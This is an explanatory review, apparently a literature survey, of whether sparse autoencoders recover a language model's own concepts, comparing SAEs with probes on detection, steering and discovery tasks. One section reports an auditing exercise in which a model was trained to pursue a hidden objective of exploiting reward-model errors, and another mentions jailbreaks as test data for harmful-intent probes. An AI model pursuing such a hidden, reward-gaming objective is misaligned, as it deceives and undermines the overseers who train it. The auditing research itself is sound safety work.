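However, consistency is easy to overrate, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Principal component analysis always gives the same directions for the same data, but few people take those directions to be a network's concepts.

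### A different size

If a network has a definite set of concepts, a small dictionary should contain some of them and a large enough one should contain them all. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. It defines a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that no feature breaks down into others.

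"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes an experiment with eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 units. Units from larger SAEs were added to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the new unit carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the new unit duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Both outcomes were common. In the SAE with 1,536 units, 657 had no close match in the one with 768, including a unit for the phrase "make sure".

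Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones may merge concepts to reduce the number of active units, as with "polite request". Given three colours and three shapes, for example, an SAE could have six units, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on a blue square. It could also have nine units, one for each combination, with only one active.

To find out whether real SAEs do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, treating them as activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units to describe 49,152 directions, and used about four for each. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the units and asked it to pick the original direction from five options. It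 was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that the features of a large SAE have internal structure, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not one of GPT-2's categories. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Also, if a network should treat Einstein much as it treats other scientists, it makes sense for his direction to point partly towards theirs, even if the network has a separate category for him.

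Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and use the one that suits the task. This is sensible advice, but a researcher's choice of size can then determine whether there is a separate category for Einstein.

### When is there one right answer?

Activations alone cannot determine which concepts produced them. Squires and Ravikumar give the example of a network with two possible activations, $u$ and $v$, each occurring on half of the inputs. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces $u$ and one that always produces $v$. Or one concept could occur on three quarters of the inputs, producing $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while a second concept occurs on the remaining quarter and always produces $v$. The second account also predicts $u$ on 3/4 ×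 2/3 = 1/2 of inputs, so both fit the data equally well. But $v$ indicates a single concept in the first account and could come from either concept in the second.

The remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed until only one is left, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the concepts. The 2015 study of the auditory cortex did this by looking for components whose weights were distributed least like a bell curve. For SAEs, the restriction is sparsity.

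Song and colleagues adapt a classical theorem about when sparsity is enough to determine a dictionary's directions. It requires that two different sets of strengths, each using at most $k$ units, never give the same activation. The three directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) meet this condition for $k = 1$. They don't meet it for $k = 2$ if strengths can be negative, because the first two at strength 1 add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is also the third at strength −1. If a dictionary meets the condition and the data cover enough combinations of concepts, any other dictionary that meets it and reproduces the data equally sparsely must have the same directions.

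"Enough combinations" is a demanding condition. For $n$ directions with $k$ active at a time, the theorem relies on a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples. Song and colleagues tried a case with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, three active at a time, for which the formula gives about 940,000 examples. With only 50,000, a TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97. But for an SAE with 16,384 units and 64 active, the formula gives a number with more than 350 digits, so the theorem explains how recovery is possible but doesn't guarantee it for any real language model.

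The researchers also gave the SAE the right number of units and the right $k$, which nobody knows for a language model. The choice of SAE design is also unsettled. An SAE with the older L1 penalty scored only 0.63 on the artificial data, but Paulo and Belrose found that on real activations the L1 designs agreed more across seeds than TopK did.

### The atomic theory

The most ambitious defence of dictionary learning is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026). It assumes that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" directions, with at most $K$ active on any input, and works out what SAEs should then find.

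They first assume that the atoms occur in all combinations and at independently varying strengths, and prove that no other dictionary can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active units. A dictionary with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ active units, and one with the same number of directions and the same $K$ must be the same dictionary.

The condition about varying strengths explains the problem with blue squares. If "blue" and "square" are each either fully present or absent, an SAE can represent a blue square with one active unit instead of two. But if an input can be very blue and only slightly square, say at strengths 2 and 1, a unit that adds both equally can't represent it alone. The SAE then needs a second active unit, so the compound unit no longer reduces the number of active units. Whether an SAE should find the parts or the compound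 therefore depends partly on how the strengths of the parts vary, which is a fact about the network and its inputs.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg therefore prove a second result, the "recovery principle". Number the atoms from the most common to the rarest, and let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. A good dictionary with $m$ units, trained with suitable sparsity, recovers atom $i$ if

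$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The sum in brackets is the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and the dictionary recovers rarer atoms, while the common ones stay.

This makes the theory testable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. One model was from Google and the other was based on Llama. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in all five larger sizes. If features simply split into finer ones as dictionaries grow, far fewer should have had matches.

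The larger dictionaries also seemed to separate meanings that smaller ones had combined in a single feature. In the dictionary with 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. General categories remained alongside specific ones, as in a chain from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns".

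The theory also predicts that some general features should disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones. A feature for words beginning with "a" followed this pattern, but it no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active units as the largest ones. Much of the splitting that worried Leask and colleagues may therefore come from allowing too few active units.

These results are the best reason so far to think that there is something definite for SAEs to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that the results don't establish that the atoms exist. Embedding models are also used for a different task from models that write text, so the same persistence in the middle layers of a chatbot would be more convincing. The 70% measures survival only from smaller to larger dictionaries. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many units as the one with 4,096, so nearly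 all of its features are new, and their survival is untested.

### The network or the text?

To see how far an SAE's categories depend on its training text, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg divided their data in several ways, for example by whether a set was built from Wikipedia, and trained an SAE on each part. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched from one part to another, so a change of text replaced roughly two fifths to three quarters of the dictionary. Similarity between the texts does not explain the whole overlap, because principal component analysis matched a median of only 1% of directions and a maximum of 15%.

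The categories an SAE finds also depend on the amount of text used in training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on different numbers of activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed them almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those from the larger run. With 50 million, 29% did. An SAE can therefore pass the usual tests of quality long before its categories stabilize.

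The researchers also tried training on activations chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Random samples gave better reconstructions, but the varied ones usually gave features that were easier for a language model to describe. So which features look clearest depends on how researchers choose the training data.

In a 2025 study that Gerasimov and colleagues cite, Cho and colleagues tried to reduce this influence by training SAEs on text that the language model had written. They found that features became more consistent across seeds. This approach would probably appeal to Buzsáki, who stresses the patterns that a brain generates by itself. Such text is closer to the model's own activity, although the model learned to write from human text.

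A more drastic test is to remove everything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. These networks can't do anything useful with language. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on their activations, had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and tested whether the descriptions could be used to tell where the features were active.

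In many cases, especially with the larger models, the descriptions from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each appearance of a token got a new random list of numbers. This suggests that the categories come from the tokens in the input. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat" even in an untrained network.

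Researchers often treat clear, easily described features as proof that they have found something the network learned, and the experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that this inference is unsound. It does not show that SAE features are meaningless in general. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In random networks, most features responded to only one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

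### What each design can find

The recovery theorems all assume that concepts are directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE also relies on a more specific assumption about concepts, which follows from the shape of the region where one of its units can be active.

| Design | Where a unit is active | What a concept has to be like |
|---|---|---|
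| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates it from everything else |
| TopK | In a set of cones around certain directions | It differs from others by angle, and all concepts need the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a particular point | It lies at a distance from other concepts |

A one-dimensional example shows how a unit can miss a concept. Most inputs have the value 0, inputs about A have the value 1, and inputs about B have the value 3. A ReLU unit that is active above 2 picks out B perfectly. But no ReLU unit can pick out A, because any unit that is active on the 1s is also active on either the 3s or the 0s.

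Hindupur and colleagues built a two-dimensional version with several clusters of points. They scored each unit by F1, which is 1 when the unit is active on every point in a cluster and no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that a line couldn't separate. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE described a cluster well only if $K$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, because it has to use the same number of units for every input.

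Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which compares an activation with a set of stored points and activates the units whose points are nearest. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and its best units were also the cleanest on activations from a vision model. They do not present it as the right answer, because it also makes assumptions about concepts and can split them too finely. They also built the clusters to violate the other designs' assumptions, and nobody knows how many of a language model's concepts violate those assumptions.

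Smaller design details, such as how freely the encoder can vary, also matter. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, compared SAEs on Pythia 160M that differed in this respect. If the encoder has to use exactly the same directions as the decoder, with no offsets, training pushes features that are active together towards right angles. With a freer encoder, they can overlap. A researcher who finds "polite" and "formal" at right angles might therefore conclude that the network treats them as unrelated, when the encoder may have helped to produce that result.

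### Curves

Days of the week lie roughly on a circle in several language models, and other concepts form curved shapes too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in one respect, such as a person's age, a temperature or a colour, and plotted the activations. They found smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around it.

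The shapes affect what the model does. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly shifted the probabilities of the model's answers. On this evidence, there is as much reason to count a curve as one of the network's categories as there is to count any straight direction.

An SAE can describe a circle in two ways. A circle lies in a plane, and three directions 120 degrees apart can reach any point in that plane, with two active at a time. Three features could therefore cover the whole week, though none would stand for a day. The SAE could instead have seven features, one for each day, and none for the week. Both dictionaries could reconstruct the activations well. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, with some features covering a small stretch of the curve and others overlapping in no clear pattern.

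This would explain much of the disagreement between seeds. If a network represents temperature as a curve, one SAE might cut it at 0 and 20 degrees and another at 10 and 30, and neither set of cuts would be the network's. It would also explain why strengthening one feature often works badly, since this pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features instead of single ones. Their method groups features by which ones tend to be active together and which are rarely active together. On artificial data with known shapes, the groups matched the shapes. On Llama, the method found curves that the researchers already knew about and some that they didn't. The researchers had found the known curves through an outside-in search, in which they varied the weekday and looked at what changed. They therefore needed a category chosen in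 advance to discover that the SAEs had broken up a curve.

### Families

Some concepts also fall within others. A picture of a tennis racket is a picture of tennis, so a feature for tennis should be active whenever one for tennis rackets is. Training can discourage this, because leaving the general feature off saves an active unit. Paulo and Belrose describe a known case in which a feature for words starting with "L" does not activate on "lion", because another feature for "lion" already includes that information. Researchers call this absorption, and it means that a feature that seems to represent a general category can fail to activate on arbitrary examples of it.

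Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out requirements for a good hierarchy of features and tested SAEs trained on images. For example, a general feature should be active whenever a more specific one is, usually at least as strongly, and the two should tend to rise together. They found reasonable candidate features for hierarchies but few good hierarchies. The main cause was absorption, including a milder form in which a strongly active "tennis racket" feature weakens the "tennis" feature without switching it off.

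This seems to conflict with the chain from food to hash browns in the atomic theory's largest dictionary. But the two studies used different kinds of network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also mostly asked whether some feature picks out each level of a hierarchy, while Grandien and colleagues asked whether the levels behave properly together. Both can be right, because a dictionary may contain a "tennis" feature that activates unreliably.

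### What would make a category the network's own?

One test is stability, since a network's own categories should not depend on the random seed or the size of the dictionary. Common features tend to reappear across seeds and sizes, and a fair number also reappear when the text changes, but dictionaries as a whole are not as stable. Most of these comparisons are also between SAEs of the same type, which are built on the same assumptions about what a concept is and can agree for that reason. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be stronger evidence, but Hindupur and colleagues' results suggest that there will be less of it.

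Another answer is to test for causal effect, since a distinction that makes no difference to the network's behaviour is hard to call the network's own. Many SAE features do have effects, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude, and removing stable features harms GPT-2's predictions. But so do plenty of directions that nobody would attribute to the network. Claude's 171 emotion vectors were derived from a list of words, and they changed its behaviour too. An effect shows that the network responds to changes along a direction, but not that the network's own distinction lies along that direction rather than a nearby one.

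Economy of description is the most promising of the three, because it can favour one division over another without relying on a human vocabulary. Economy is also why "mine" and "yours" were better categories than "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT. The atomic theory defines economy exactly, as using few directions in total as well as few at a time. Counting only active units would favour a single unit for "blue square" over separate units for "blue" and "square".

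There is still little evidence for economy. SAEs on two embedding models behave roughly as expected if an economical set of atoms exists, but nobody has shown that a particular dictionary is the most economical one for a model that writes text. A dictionary's quality also depends on what it is meant to describe. The ordinary SAE that assigned hundreds of units to a direction the model barely used may have been an efficient description of the activations but a poor one of what the model did with them.

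So it is reasonable to treat a feature as the network's own if it is common, recurs across training runs and changes the output when removed, but not merely because it appears in a large dictionary. However, the recovery principle implies that rare concepts are the last to be recovered reliably, and how rare a concept is depends on the text that researchers chose. A model may rarely engage in deception when processing ordinary web text, so researchers who keep only the features that recur across SAEs trained on such text could easily discard the ones they most wanted to find.

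## Which approach does better when the results can be scored?

Researchers can compare probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by scoring them on the same task, even without a list of the language model's true concepts. Probes and other simple methods usually score higher when the researchers supply the concept. SAEs have a better record when the task is to find the concept, though fewer studies have tested this.

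### When researchers supply the concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy, or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at the last token. An ordinary probe learns from all the numbers in the activation. Their SAE probe first converts the activation into features, keeps the 16 or 128 whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fits a classifier to those. They hoped this would help when examples were scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that sees only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data.

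To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and then measures it on fresh examples. When SAE probes were added to the options, the practitioner picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't meaningfully help when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

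One task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate this limitation.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when the SAE probes used features from every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes, which used only the last token, beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to do so. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising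 results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

One of their results does favour SAEs. A well-known dataset marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than a logistic regression probe. The probe learned its direction from the labels, including the wrong ones, whereas the SAE learned the feature's direction from activations alone and the researchers used the labels only to select the feature. However, logistic regression also helped them spot mislabelled sentences, and the three voting models may share some mistakes.

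### Detection and steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

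These are the average scores for the main methods. LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute, and ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
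| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the SAE's loss on detection came from choosing features by their automatic labels. Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from those labels, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it, yet the SAE scored only 0.695. When they ignored the labels and used the training examples to pick the best feature in the same dictionary, the score rose to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the linear probe. Wu and colleagues blame the labels for at least part of the poor performance, because automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

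Better selection left the SAE's steering score about the same. Among the outside-in methods, the difference of means steered better than the SAE, but the linear probe steered worse, even though it was among the best detectors. A direction that separates two sets of texts well does not necessarily steer the model well.

Peng and colleagues offer two further explanations for why SAEs did worse. First, an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier built on it is at a disadvantage. Second, developers train chat models to follow instructions, so asking for a concept in the prompt is a good way to get it. The second explanation applies to every method that edits activations, and prompting did beat all of them.

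### Google DeepMind's decision

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test closer to practical safety work. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. To make the task harder, they also included harmless requests disguised as harmful ones, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained on some jailbreaks and disguises and tested on others.

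Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also worked on similar requests, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions lose some of the relevant information.

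The team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues say that this test alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had also reported failures, and the few successes mostly involved niche tasks. They did not give up on SAEs altogether. The features had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, and Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, later released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

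Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many other concepts into a useful direction and the SAE correctly lacks a feature for it. In both cases, a developer who needs to detect harmful intent should use the probe. But if the second explanation is correct, the SAE scored lower because it described the model accurately, so we can't tell from the scores which method is closer to the model's own categories.

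Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the test in a discussion of the post. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts, a probe limited to a few of those parts might not generalise better to new jailbreaks. In this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

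### A partial recovery in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the AxBench steering test with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking and law, where people tag their own posts with words such as "baseball". They measured how well each SAE feature predicted each tag and kept only the best matches.

Steering with these features scored close to LoRA's result in the original benchmark, and at several of the sites the two were about equal. Prompting still did best overall, but its lead mostly disappeared when answers were scored only on whether they included the concept. Random features with their usual automatic labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found.

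This supports the view that many SAE features can steer a model when the label is right, but it does not show that an SAE can steer a model towards any concept a user wants. Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from a list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good feature. The tags were also simpler than the automatic labels, and prompting scores rose too. The method is partly outside-in, because the improvement came from matching features to categories that people had already chosen.

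### When the concept is the answer

What makes people click on a headline? A researcher could test surprise, anger or any other concept on a list, but might not think of the one that matters. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use an SAE to produce the candidates:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train an SAE on these lists.
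2. A regression selects the few features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks.
3. A language model labels each selected feature, and the label becomes a hypothesis.

The method was tested on news headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more engagement, while those with a question directed at the reader got less. Republican speeches were more likely to discuss illegal immigration, and Democratic ones to criticise tax breaks for the wealthy. Diners who planned to return gave higher ratings. Of the 60 hypotheses from the three datasets, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three baseline methods. Some of the hypotheses about headlines and speeches were new, although researchers had already studied both datasets in detail.

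The regression selects a feature, but the hypothesis is the label, so the method works only if the two agree. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the label can lose. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. Then

$$S(\text{label}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \frac{1-q}{r}$$

Here the agreement $q$ is the smaller of two fractions: how often the label fits when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the label fits. The number $r$ is the smaller of the fraction of texts that the label does not fit and the fraction on which the feature is inactive. Suppose 70% of headlines with an active feature do well, compared with 50% of the others, so $S(\text{feature})$ is 0.2. If $q$ is 0.95 and $r$ is 0.9, the label must make a difference of at least 0.2 − 0.05/0.9, or about 0.14. If $q$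 is only 0.8, the bound falls below zero, so the formula no longer guarantees that the label makes any difference.

The SAE supplies a long list of candidates that are easy to describe. Peng and colleagues report that the hypotheses were better than those from the same procedure without an SAE, in which the regression selected numbers directly from the embedding. The hypotheses were also better than those from prompting a language model, which could consider only a few examples at a time. The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so a current model might do better.

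Peng and colleagues also explain why a flawed feature does less harm in discovery, where it only has to suggest the right idea. A "living room" feature that misses French text is a bad detector of living rooms. But if it led a researcher to suspect that living rooms affect house prices, the researcher could mark every advertisement that mentions one, in any language, and test the idea without the feature.

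Researchers have used similar methods to compare language models. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats features as tags on models' answers and looks for tags that are more common in one model's answers than in another's. It found that Grok 4 took more care than other leading models to state its assumptions. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used features to examine the data from which models learn what people prefer. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to mark down answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

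These methods also face the problem of baselines. A follow-up to Movva and colleagues' work, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), lets researchers name other variables for the regression to control for. The regression is then less likely to pick a feature that merely accompanies the real cause, but researchers have to know which variables to name.

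### The hidden-objective audit

In a 2025 safety exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of pleasing the systems that score answers during training, even by exploiting those systems' errors. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them about the objective. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

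This was a discovery task in Peng and colleagues' sense, because the teams did not know which concept they were looking for. But the success of teams that used several methods doesn't show how much the SAE added. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages close in meaning to a query, had proved a good baseline. It needs no access to the model's activations. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. That conclusion depends on having the training data, which outside auditors often lack.

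### Two kinds of unknown

Peng and colleagues argue that these results are consistent, because SAEs tend to do worse than other methods when people want to act on a known concept, and to do well when people want to discover an unknown one. This distinction is useful for choosing a tool, but "unknown" here includes any concept, however familiar, that the researcher could not have named as the answer.

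A study can therefore count as discovering an unknown concept when the concept is familiar and only its link to the outcome is new. Surprise, illegal immigration and food safety were all familiar categories, and the discovery was that surprise predicted clicks, illegal immigration predicted party, and food safety predicted ratings. There is much weaker evidence that a study can find a category people do not already have.

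The procedure makes such a finding unlikely because its last step turns every feature into a phrase, which then has to predict the outcome. If a feature tracks something real that no short phrase describes, its label will match it poorly and the hypothesis will probably fail, so features that fit existing language tend to score higher.

Some results fall between familiar and unfamiliar concepts. Peng and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic traced a model's addition of 36 and 59. One active feature stood for sums of roughly 40 and roughly 50, another stood for a final digit of 5, and together they led to 95. People don't usually have a category for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50", but they can understand it at once. In another case, the model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it" and already had an active feature for "rabbit", the last word of the next line. The concept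 of a rabbit is familiar, but it was surprising that the model had selected its rhyme so early, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on the features. Evidence for less familiar concepts comes mainly from work on the chess program AlphaZero, which did not rely on SAEs.

Outside-in methods can also supply a long list of candidates. Wu and colleagues released supervised directions for about 16,000 concepts, as many as a typical small SAE dictionary has, and someone could search those for predictors of clicks in the same way. But Wu and colleagues took their concepts from SAE labels, so the categories still came from an SAE. A fairer comparison would use a list of the same length written by a language model that hadn't seen any features.

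The division into known and unknown concepts also leaves out cases where researchers know the concept but cannot get examples that isolate it. Suppose a classifier has to infer people's professions from short biographies, and all the doctors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers know gender may be influencing the classifier, but a probe trained to detect gender on this data might detect profession instead. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had a person read descriptions of the SAE features that such a classifier used and remove the features related to gender. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in problems like this, and puts only about 35% of it in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so this task was easier than it had seemed. A concept such as deception may be much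 harder to remove by deleting words.

### Scoring against a human list

Researchers can score SAEs directly on board games, because they can list the facts that a model needs to represent. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on a model that predicts chess moves and another 500 on Othello-GPT. For chess, their main list has 768 entries such as "there is a knight on F3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

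They used two scores. For *coverage*, they found the feature that best matches each entry, measured the match by F1, and averaged the results. For *reconstruction*, they took every feature that is at least 95% reliable as a sign of some entry and checked how much of the board could be recovered from these features together.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
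|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The large difference between trained and random networks is good evidence that the SAEs found something the networks learned. Heap and colleagues found that automatic descriptions of features often fail to show this difference.

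The difference between the two scores suggests that the SAEs divided the board differently from the researchers. Suppose an SAE has two features for a knight on f3, one for when the king has castled and one for when it has not. Each is always right when active, but covers only half the cases. The best match then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The SAE still gets full credit for reconstruction, because one of the two features is always active when the knight is there. An SAE therefore gets a lower coverage score for making finer distinctions than the researchers did, even if the network makes them too.

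The linear probes score higher partly because the researchers trained them on the entries in the list. A feature for something not on the list adds nothing to the score, however important it is to the network. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues added a second list of strategic properties, such as pins, but they chose these from their own knowledge and from earlier research. They acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

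Karvonen and colleagues' list for Othello classifies discs as black or white, but their SAE features usually followed "mine" and "yours", as Nanda's probes had. To avoid the mismatch, they used only positions where White was about to move, so "mine" always meant white. If they had scored every position against black and white, SAEs that had found the categories the network actually uses would have scored poorly. They knew to avoid this only because someone had already discovered the right categories, which nobody has done for most of what a language model represents.

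Benchmarks for language models have the same weakness. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them, both based on the method Marks and colleagues used on the biographies, could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. The most reliable test was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks. The best available measure of an inside-out method is therefore how well its features match categories people chose. Even that test was poor at distinguishing SAEs with similar designs.

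Researchers can score an SAE without relying on human categories by generating artificial activations from directions they chose, so that they know what it should recover. In one such test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. By contrast, Song and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered nearly all of its 16 artificial directions, so the result depends a good deal on how researchers build the data. They have to decide how many concepts there are, how often each occurs and which ones occur together, and nobody knows which choices would match a language model.

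## What do human names add to the categories, and what do they hide?

Researchers who generate artificial activations know what each direction stands for. When they study a real language model, they get a numbered list of features and have to name them. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and they identify concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. By this standard, a feature that tracks something real but indescribable is uninterpretable. The standard is practical, because a feature that nobody can describe is hard to use, but it makes a feature's quality depend partly on whether a phrase for it exists.

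### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually name features through automated interpretation. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, have a language model write a phrase for what the passages share, and test how well the phrase alone predicts where the feature will be active in new text.

Researchers at OpenAI made this procedure popular in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by how closely the predicted activity followed the real activity, where 1 is a perfect score. Over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Other researchers then applied the procedure to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline for this, with five new ways to score a label. In detection, a common scoring method,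 a language model is given a label and a set of texts and predicts which texts activate the feature.

A detection score depends heavily on which texts are in the set. Suppose that a feature labelled "coffee" actually responds to words that start with "coff":

| New text | Is the feature active? | Does "coffee" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "a cup of coffee" | Yes | Yes |
| "they closed the coffin" | Yes | No |
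| "an espresso after lunch" | No | Yes |
| "the train was late" | No | No |

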